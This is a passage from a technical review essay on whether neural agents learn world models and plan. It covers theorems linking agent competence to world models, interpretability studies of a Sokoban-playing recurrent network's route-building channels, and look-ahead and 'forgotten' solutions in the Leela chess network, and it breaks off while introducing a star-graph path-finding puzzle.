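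The main step is a lemma about bets. Suppose the better of two bets wins with probability ½ + *m* and the worse with probability ½ − *m*, where *m* is the margin. An agent that chooses the worse bet with probability *w* reduces its chance of winning by 2*mw*. Dividing this by the best possible chance gives the regret:

δ = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

With a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins 75% of the time and the regret is two thirds of *w*, the probability that the agent chooses wrongly. An agent with a regret of at most 0.1 therefore chooses wrongly at most 15% of the time. With a margin of 0.01, an agent could choose wrongly every time and still have a regret below 0.04, so low regret is not evidence that an agent can pick the better of two nearly even bets.

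The weaker assumption leads to a weaker conclusion. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, deeper goals can make the error arbitrarily small. But Nayebi's bound on the average error includes a term that is at least as large as the average regret and does not shrink with depth. In an environment with 20 states, the transition probabilities average 0.05, so guessing zero for all of them would give an average error of 0.05. If the agent's average regret is above 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing better than this guess.

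Agents often cannot observe the full state of their environment. For these cases, Nayebi uses bets on whether a particular sequence of actions will lead to particular observations. An agent with low average regret must get most of these bets right when the odds are not close to even. But the bets show only which result is more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments in which an optimal agent would place exactly the same bets, although some of the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the agent must also choose between bets and lotteries with known odds. If it prefers betting on an event to a lottery with a 60% chance of winning, but prefers a 70% lottery to betting on the event, then the agent acts as if the event is 60% to 70% likely.

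*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choices and hidden states but still requires the agent to do well at every goal. The failure rate must be below ½, because an agent that flips a coin at every either-or choice already has at least half the best possible chance of success. The paper also simplifies the goals to a choice between two sequences, such as one success and a run of failures. If an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row, the probability of success must be between about 0.276 and 0.318.

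Cifuentes's result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and only the opening bet takes any reasoning. The goals also refer to the environment's real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without any sign of having done so. The result therefore shows that an optimal agent's opening bets reflect the probabilities, but not that the agent can navigate the environment. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness.

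### What must an agent remember?

To choose well, an agent must remember any information that its next choice depends on and its current observation leaves out. Nayebi proves this for pairs of histories that end in the same observation but require opposite bets. If both histories leave the agent's memory in the same state, it bets the same way after both and does badly after at least one. When each bet has a margin of at least 0.25, the average regret over the two histories is at least one third.

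*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out from experience which of several environments they are in. In earlier theorems about world models, the agent receives the task or the environment as an input. The 2026 paper proves that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually reach that state with a different memory in each.

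They tested this in a corridor that leads to a junction, with one destination above it and another below. The agent received its destination as an input, but the up and down controls were reversed in half of the test conditions. An agent without memory reached the right destination 19% of the time, although always committing to one arm would have achieved 50%. An agent with access to its last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent networks succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. When any of the agents first arrived at the junction, a probe could not predict from its activations which controls applied, because nothing in the corridor revealed this. When agents with memory came back after trying one arm, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time.

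Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict the value of a rich set of additional goals, one can decode from it how the environment responds to each action. This condition on the memory is a further assumption that does not follow from good performance. At the junction, an agent only has to remember whether the controls are reversed, and it could then use a fixed rule for each case without planning.

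### From a world model to planning

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The theorems about goals use the term in roughly this implicit sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

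The information may also be spread across many separate responses. In the door example, the robot only chooses between *a* and *b*, and the estimate of 0.65 comes from comparing its choices for different values of *k*. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true of the activations from many runs taken together, but the theorem does not require the activations from any single run to contain the probability. Li and colleagues' test is more informative about mechanism, because it requires that a simple function can recover the state of the world from the activations and that later layers use this information.

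A lookup table can satisfy these theorems, and for the goals in the 2025 proof it need not be very large. With 20 states, five actions and 20 possible outcomes, there are 2,000 transitions to estimate. If the agent makes 100 attempts at each, *k* can take 101 values, so the table needs 202,000 opening bets, which take up about 25 kilobytes at one bit each. Another 400 entries can specify which action to take in each state to reach each destination. The table contains a world model, because you can work out the environment's probabilities from the points at which the bets switch. But an agent using the table doesn't predict anything when it acts, even though whoever filled in the table needed the probabilities.

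A more compact agent could store the 2,000 probabilities and compare *k* with the expected number of successes. It would use a world model to choose between outcomes, which is arguably a rudimentary kind of planning. The theorems apply to both this agent and the table, so they cannot show which one a successful network resembles.

No physical table could cover every composite goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. An agent that does well at all of them has to compute its responses, and planning with its world model would be one way to do so. This is the strongest case for planning that one can build on the theorems, but it relies on the earlier argument about size, which does not exclude compact heuristics. The Manhattan taxi network, for example, has an accurate map but steers by the direction of its destination without comparing routes.

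The theorems provide even less information about whether an agent has goals of its own. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues derive the environment from the policy and the goal. Someone else supplies that goal, so the result would be the same for an agent that only follows instructions and for one that also has its own objective. Theorems that treat coherent choice as utility maximisation start instead from an agent's preferences.

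Ordinary training also does not guarantee the competence that the theorems assume. A chess network is usually trained only to win, not on thousands of bets about what each move will lead to. Captured pieces do not come back, so a player also cannot get from any position to any other within a game. Real-world agents see only part of their surroundings, which also change over time. Nayebi's assumptions about average regret and hidden states are more realistic, but the agent still has to do well on the particular bets in the proof. Nayebi stresses that an agent only needs to make the distinctions that its tasks test. A trained network could therefore have an accurate model of whatever its training tested and a poor one of everything else. Finding out whether it also plans requires experiments on its internal workings, such as those by Bush and colleagues on a network that solves box-pushing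 puzzles.

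## Do networks trained on box-pushing puzzles learn to plan?

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes until every box is on a marked target square. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so the level is lost if that corner is not a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also lose the level if that target is at the mouth of a corridor and another box is still at the far end. No known method can solve every level in a manageable time as the boards grow.

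In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), to play Sokoban. Its activations form channels with the same layout as the board. The version that most later work examines has three layers with 32 channels each. Each layer updates the activations at a square mainly from those in the three-by-three block around it. Before every move the network runs through its three layers three times, with each run called a tick, and it carries its internal state over to the next move. The DRC has no built-in simulator or search algorithm, yet it rivalled systems that have both, such as MuZero.

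### Thinking time and pacing

Guez and colleagues inferred from the network's behaviour that it plans. It learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes, and solved more levels if it could process the opening position several times before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with about 1.3 million weights and found that six extra steps of processing raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early without them.

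The trained network also gained processing time in ordinary play by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began within the first five moves, and making the network process the puzzle for six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced circles with pauses of the same length, at least the next 30 moves stayed the same in at least 60% of levels. After they retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still for many of the steps it would have spent walking.

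However, extra time could also help a network that doesn't plan. Information mostly travels one square per layer, so even a fixed rule that depends on a distant wall may need several ticks to take effect. Researchers had to look at the network's activations to find out what it computed during the extra time.

### Reading and rewriting the routes

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and probed it for two facts about its future behaviour at each square: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes that read a three-by-three block of activations scored about 0.93 out of 1 at identifying future pushes in a given direction, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Probes that read the same block of the board itself scored about 0.4.

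The decoded pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it reassigned boxes to different targets. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the routes became steadily better predictions of what the network went on to do.

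They then designed levels that could be solved by a short or a long route, and edited the network's activations to make it take the long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the vector that the probe associated with "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. When they edited the player's path, the network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they edited a box's path, it did so in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time for the player and 4% to 32% of the time for boxes.

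Another set of 200 levels had a target at the entrance to a corridor, with one box beside the target and a second at the far end of the corridor. Without extra time, the network solved none of them because it pushed the first box onto the target and blocked the corridor. Given a few steps to process the position, it solved the vast majority. Bush and colleagues produced a similar improvement without the extra time by editing the network's state to represent the player later stepping into the corridor. This is better evidence of planning than a detour, since the network changed an earlier push to fit information about a later move.

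Single edits worked less reliably on hard standard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed a box's planned direction and got the corresponding push 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without immediately stranding the box. Once they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it, which would not happen if it were following a stored route.

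### Plans in single channels

A probe combines many activations, and some of them may only correlate with the ones that matter. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels contain the plan, so they could read it without probes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that the player will push a box down from there. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", of which 20 represent how boxes move, 10 represent how the player moves and 29 combine directions. Most of the other 37 mark the next move or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

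Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps away. This division matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, and then appears in a short-term one.

To test their labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the box and player channels to make the network choose a different move, which worked 88.1% of the time. Editing the player channels alone worked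 only 53.2% of the time, partly because these channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

### One puzzle, step by step

The weights connecting the path channels show how the network builds a route. For example, suppose a three-by-three area of open floor has squares A, B, C in the top row, D, E, F in the middle row and G, H, I in the bottom row. A box stands on A and its target is I. Two routes need only one turn: down through D to G and then right, or right through B to C and then down.

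The network first marks the ends of possible routes. Weights that respond to the box activate A in the "down" and "right" channels. Weights that respond to the target activate H in the "right" channel and F in the "down" channel, because one push from either square would bring a box to I.

Other weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. A forward kernel copies "down" from A to D, where the box would be after one push. A backward kernel copies "right" from H to G, where the box would be one push before reaching H. The two fragments now meet, since pushing the box down from D takes it to G. The other route forms in the same way, from A to B and from F back to C. Where a route turns, separate kernels pass activation from one direction to another, but they are weaker, so the network tends to extend routes straight ahead. Negative contributions at walls and at the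 target stop a route from extending further.

Both routes are now complete, and A is active in two channels at once. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the slightly stronger one soon turns the other off. When Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on a level like this, the two directions started out almost equal. During the second step, "down" became dominant because its channel reinforces itself a little more, and the route that began with "right" faded. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

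To push the box down from A, the player must first reach the square above A. The player channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, and use their own kernels to extend a path from the player's position to that square. A last group of channels picks out the direction at the player's current square, which becomes the next move.

### Dead ends and larger boards

The same kernels remove routes that fail. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels for straight lines are stronger. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. The second wall produced a strong negative activation, which the extension kernels spread back along the route just as they spread positive ones. As the route weakened at the junction, the alternative route became active and connected with the route from the box.

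When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the second wall positive, the network formed a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was collapsing beside a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the collapse 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term channels, where competition between directions also produces negative activations.

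The network trained only on boards that were 10 by 10, counting the outer walls. On much larger boards, the activations faded before a route was complete. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger kernels should carry the activations further, so they multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2. The network's final stage accepts only the original board size, so they replaced it with a small probe. The strengthened network then solved a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at that strength. A correlation alone would have given the researchers no reason to expect this success on the larger board.

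Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. This competition appeared in the original network after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps. All five networks have the same design and learned the same game, so these results show only that this combination reliably produces the mechanism.

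In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to Bush and colleagues' paper. On average, they recovered 75.8% of that paper's 11 main findings. They did better with probes than with interventions, and missed that the network plans from both ends. The study re-examines a known case, so it does not extend the evidence to new games. Its scoring also measures agreement with the original paper, which Chung co-wrote.

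### How much of this is planning?

The network builds routes for levels it has never seen and revises them before the player has moved, which stored responses would not explain. It uses rules of thumb, such as the preference for straight lines, but these guide how routes grow rather than directly choosing the moves.

The extension kernels amount to part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction and where walls block a push. But the channels hold only routes over the current board, whereas a chess program's search holds the whole board after each move.

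By Bush and colleagues' criteria for planning, there is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but narrower evidence that it evaluates them. The network predicts that a route will run into a wall, and this prediction causes it to drop the route, as the forced-activation experiment confirms. That is enough to count as planning, though the prediction involves only one box and one obstacle.

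Sokoban is hard largely because boxes interact, and the known mechanism explains those interactions least well. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the network kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. The corridor levels show that it can take a later box into account, but nobody has traced that computation through the weights the way researchers have traced the planning of a single route.

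### Search or an elaborate heuristic?

Researchers have disagreed about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues compared its method to bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that works from the start and the goal at once. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once or represented how good each plan was. The processing time it needed also did not match the number of positions that A*, a conventional search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 work removes the first objection by showing that two complete routes can be active together until one suppresses the other.

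The second objection is harder to settle, because the network does not seem to score routes by their length. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a starting state with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one, which arrived with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. So the network favours whichever route connects first, and it normally finds short routes because they take fewer ticks to build.

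Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, has the same property, so the property need not be a mere side effect of the network's wiring. The algorithm explores outward from the start one step at a time and finds a shortest path because that path arrives first, without comparing the lengths of complete paths. The network generates several candidate routes and compares them through a race between activations, so "search" seems a fair description of how it finds a route for a box. The search is unreliable, since small biases in the weights can decide the outcome, and nobody has shown that the network searches through whole solutions to a level.

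### What plays the part of an objective?

During reinforcement learning, the network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 per step. Researchers have not yet identified anything in the network that corresponds to this score as a whole. Activation spreads from targets and negative values spread from obstacles, so the strength of a route partly reflects whether it is worth following. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, call this "sort of a value function". But the network's choice of the 13-square route shows that this function leaves out the penalty for each step. The network also outputs an estimate of its future reward, which it probably obtains by counting the squares on its planned routes. If so, the estimate results from the plan and plays no part in choosing it.

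Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as the first clear example of an agentic mesa-optimizer. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. The network represents the targets' locations in channels separate from the routes, but the rule that boxes belong on targets exists only in the weights that start routes at targets, and those weights are part of the planner itself. The edits to routes do not test whether one can change the objective without changing the planner. One could test this by moving a target inside the network, leaving the picture of the board unchanged, and checking whether the routes re-form around the new location. Even a positive result would show only that the network plans towards whatever it represents as a target, not that it could plan towards a different kind of outcome.

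### Does it depend on recurrence and a grid?

The DRC is unusually well suited to this algorithm. Its channels have the same layout as the board, it applies the same weights at every square, and each update passes information to neighbouring squares. So once the network learns to extend a route by one square, it can do so anywhere on the board, and repeated ticks extend the route further. The network could also learn this algorithm gradually, since even a route of two or three squares helps with easy levels.

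Recurrence helps, as Hubinger and colleagues expected, but is not essential. In their slides, Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a ResNet, a network without recurrence, plans iteratively across its layers. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar evidence in their 2024 paper. A probe could predict the ResNet's future pushes about as well as the DRC's, and the plan improved through the early and middle layers. Because the ResNet starts afresh at every move, its plan did not improve from one move to the next. The ResNet had more than twice as many weights as the DRC but solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%.

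The ResNet still processes the board as a grid, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks without that structure. Taufeeque and colleagues allow that a transformer might learn a different algorithm, and the best evidence on that is a transformer that looks ahead in chess. The method can also change with the game. Bush and colleagues found signs that a DRC trained on a simplified Pac-Man plans only forward, over a distance that varies with the situation.

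Evidence from less orderly environments is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a 96-by-96 world. The agents saw only a 9-by-11 window of it. They first explored in widening loops and later returned to food by direct routes, preferring places where they had met fewer predators. A probe predicted an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

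However, these agents were also trained to report their position relative to where they started. In agents trained without this task, the probe did no better than chance, so reward for survival alone did not produce the representation. The agents' movements also follow regular patterns, which may be enough to make their future positions predictable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their case for planning on such predictions and on the agents' behaviour. They did not change an agent's expected route and check whether it then went somewhere else, a test that the Sokoban network passed.

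## Does a chess network look ahead, and does that decide its moves?

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. The network can also play alone, taking in a position and outputting a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without search to find out whether it uses information about later moves. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

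The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million weights, and unlike the Sokoban network, it has no recurrence. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. Components called attention heads can carry information between any two squares. The network scores each move using the final activations at the piece's starting and destination squares. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

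### Learning from the results of a search

Leela's search explores continuations one visit at a time. In each position it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result found so far after move *a*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave that move. *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The program plays the move with the most visits. Training adjusts the network to predict each move's share of the visits (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025).

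Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives 95% to a quiet move and 5% to a sacrifice. Of the first 100 visits, 99 go to the quiet move, with an average result of 0, and one goes to the sacrifice, with a result of 0.9. If *c* is 2, the quiet move now scores 0.19 and the sacrifice scores 1.4, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. If the sacrifice's average result stays at 0.9, the following 899 visits go to it too. It then has 901 of the 1,000 visits, and training pushes the network's probability for it from 5% towards 90%.

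Look-ahead in Leela is weaker evidence than planning in Sokoban that a hard task alone leads a network to learn to plan. The Sokoban network learned from rewards for solving levels, whereas every training example for Leela's move probabilities includes the result of a search. Hubinger and colleagues expected a network to have less need to learn search when a search is already built in. But Leela's training also encourages the network to learn one, because it has to match the search's results without running the search.

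Leela's network learns to predict the results of a search, but the search data it trains on include only the visit counts for the first move, not the lines the search examined. A large set of heuristics could predict much of this data. When a position has one decisive move, predicting the move the search visited most also means predicting the best move, which any good chess training would reward. The main gap in the evidence is that Leela cannot show whether rewards for winning would have been enough to produce look-ahead. Testing that would take a network that learned chess only from wins and losses, with no search at any stage.

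### A rook that has not moved yet

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that are hard to judge by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave a low probability to every move the solver had to find, and the full network gave each of those moves at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

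In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where nothing has happened yet.

To test this, the researchers altered each board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, in a way that changed the full network's choice of move but barely affected the small network. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's landing square had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square,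 the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

The paper also reports an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The strength of that connection is set by a single number, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

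Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. In 60% of these puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as that drop from 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

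Stored tactical patterns might explain some of these results. A network that recognised "knight to g6 with a rook able to reach h4" would depend on information at h4 even without looking ahead. The experiment with piece-specific heads is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the network computes what a piece would do from a square it has not reached. A pattern detector that did this across thousands of different positions would be performing a simple form of look-ahead.

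The puzzles are atypical chess positions, however. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects are weaker in the remaining 17%. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so their results do not show that the network compares several lines, as search would require.

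### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe's accuracy fell for later moves. It was low for the seventh, though still higher than on an untrained network. Cruz suggests that seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent, is close to the network's limit.

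The mechanism also varies with the type of position. Cruz grouped puzzles by which of the first three moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When all three land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The network therefore seems to have several specialised routes for information about later moves.

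In a set of 609 puzzles, Cruz also found that the network considers alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other. This is some evidence of search, because a network that compares lines would be expected to behave this way. But the same thing could happen if the network recognised two tactics separately and they competed for the highest probability, so the result does not establish that it works out where each line leads and compares the outcomes.

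### What strong play in one pass shows

Other networks play well without running a search during the game. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that relies heavily on search. They first called the paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* and later *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The second title is more accurate, since Stockfish did much of the searching in advance when it evaluated the training positions. Jenner and colleagues describe this network as similar to theirs in design and strength, and suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead.

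A chess program described as playing "without search" may run the network once and play the move with the highest probability. Or it may try every legal move, run the network on each resulting position, and pick the move with the best estimated result. Jenner and colleagues note that the second method plays better. But it is a one-move search outside the network, so reaching the same rating this way requires less look-ahead from each forward pass.

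A high rating from single forward passes shows that a network can reproduce much of what a search would find, but not how it does so. Jenner and colleagues had to discard most of their puzzles to get a set likely to require look-ahead, and puzzles are already harder than the average game position. A network could therefore get most of its rating from heuristics and still use look-ahead in the sharpest positions.

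### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues tested which moves the same network would choose if it stopped partway through. They adapted the logit lens to read out moves instead of words, setting the contributions of all later layers to zero but keeping the later rescaling steps. On the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, the network scored 993 when stopped at layer 5 (layers are numbered 0 to 14), 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, compared with 2,268 for the full network. The intermediate choices are therefore meaningful, though much weaker than the final ones.

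The network's ranking of the moves in its middle layers has almost nothing in common with its final ranking, so it isn't simply becoming surer of one move. In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Selecting hard puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required that, after the correct first move, the network give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution.

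Look-ahead works much as usual in these positions. The third move's landing square again has an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for this experiment, according to a test that compares this square with a random one. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But each estimate comes from a new forward pass on a board where the move has already been played. The average estimated chance of winning is only 21.6% in the puzzle position itself, and rises to 75.6% after the correct move. So the 97.0% figure shows that the network can identify a good position once it arises, but it doesn't show that the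 network identified the win while choosing its move.

### One forgotten checkmate

In one puzzle, the player to move can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen. These are the probabilities that the network gives to four of the moves at different depths:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
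| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to d7 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Queen to c8 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The network ranks the winning capture first from layer 0, but this is poor evidence of look-ahead. The next three moves at that layer are also queen captures, and all of them lose, so a simple preference for captures would explain the ranking. Layer 12 is more interesting because the winning capture's lead over the others grows there, and the same layer contains the head that carries information back from the third move.

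Then the final two layers reverse the choice. The queen's retreat to c8 avoids giving up material but leaves the player almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's estimate. When the researchers ran the network on the resulting positions, its value output gave the player a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

### A learned preference for safe play

In 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, the player gives up material, and most of the solutions begin with a check or a capture. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to play safe, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

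They measured this with formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats against a player's pieces. For each layer, they calculated how much its move probabilities would change each score on average. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess engines, the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

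Next they steered the network against these preferences. The best setting, at layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Steering with random vectors helped much less.

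Steering did not only recover lost solutions, however. It also enabled the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles in that separate set that it had not solved at any layer. Nearly all forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push towards such moves would help even if it had nothing to do with safety. Sandmann and colleagues found that the vector for the opponent's threats worked better than its association with those kinds of moves would predict. When they steered at layer 2, about three quarters of the gain still came from the final layer. These results are good evidence that a preference related to safety contributes to the reversal, but nobody has traced how the network implements it.

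Removing the final layer lowers the network's rating by about 600 points, so the layer improves play overall even though it causes some mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the training target does not favour the wrong moves. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference it had learned from more ordinary ones.

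Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with that of language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. Such a model writes several chains of thought, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so training also builds the results of a kind of search into the network. But Leela's search can find a move to which the network gives a low probability, because the search visits a move more often when it leads to good positions later. A language model learns from a correct chain of thought only if it happens to write one. They therefore expect training to correct a mistaken preference less often in these models, though they did not test this.

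### When look-ahead changes the move

Jenner and colleagues measured how much an intervention lowered the probability of the correct move in puzzles where the network already chose that move. Forgotten puzzles show that a mechanism can affect the probabilities without affecting the choice. In the checkmate puzzle, cutting the connection from the third move's landing square lowers the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, but a player that always takes the most probable move would not play the capture in either case.

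A stricter test is how often cutting the connection changes the network's top choice. Sandmann and colleagues ran this test at layer 13 on 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the top choice. Cutting the connection displaced the correct move in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because information about the third move can take other routes. They don't show whether look-ahead or simpler preferences made the correct move the top choice in the remaining puzzles.

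Bush and colleagues' criteria for planning require that plans influence what a system does. The same network can meet this requirement in one position and fail it in the next, even though its look-ahead works normally in both. Whether it fails can also depend on the program around it. Given enough time, Leela's full program finds the moves that its network discards, because its search tries them and the value output then rates the resulting positions as winning.

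## When do networks learn shortcuts instead of search?

Both rules of thumb and planning help in Sokoban and chess, so a network can improve at either game without looking far ahead. Researchers can also build path-finding puzzles in which no rule of thumb beats guessing, so a network can do well only by working out where its first step leads. These puzzles are a good test of whether training produces planning when a task requires it. Often training does not produce planning, and small changes to the training data or the required output can determine whether it does.

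### A puzzle without local clues

In a star graph, several arms of equal length run outward from a central node. The network receives a list of the connections between nodes, called edges, in random order. It also receives a start, which is the central node, and a target at the end of one arm, and it must name the nodes on the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms. The start is node 4, the target is node 7, and the edges are

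5–10, 2–7, 4–9, 1–3, 8–2, 4–5, 10–6, 4–8, 9–1.

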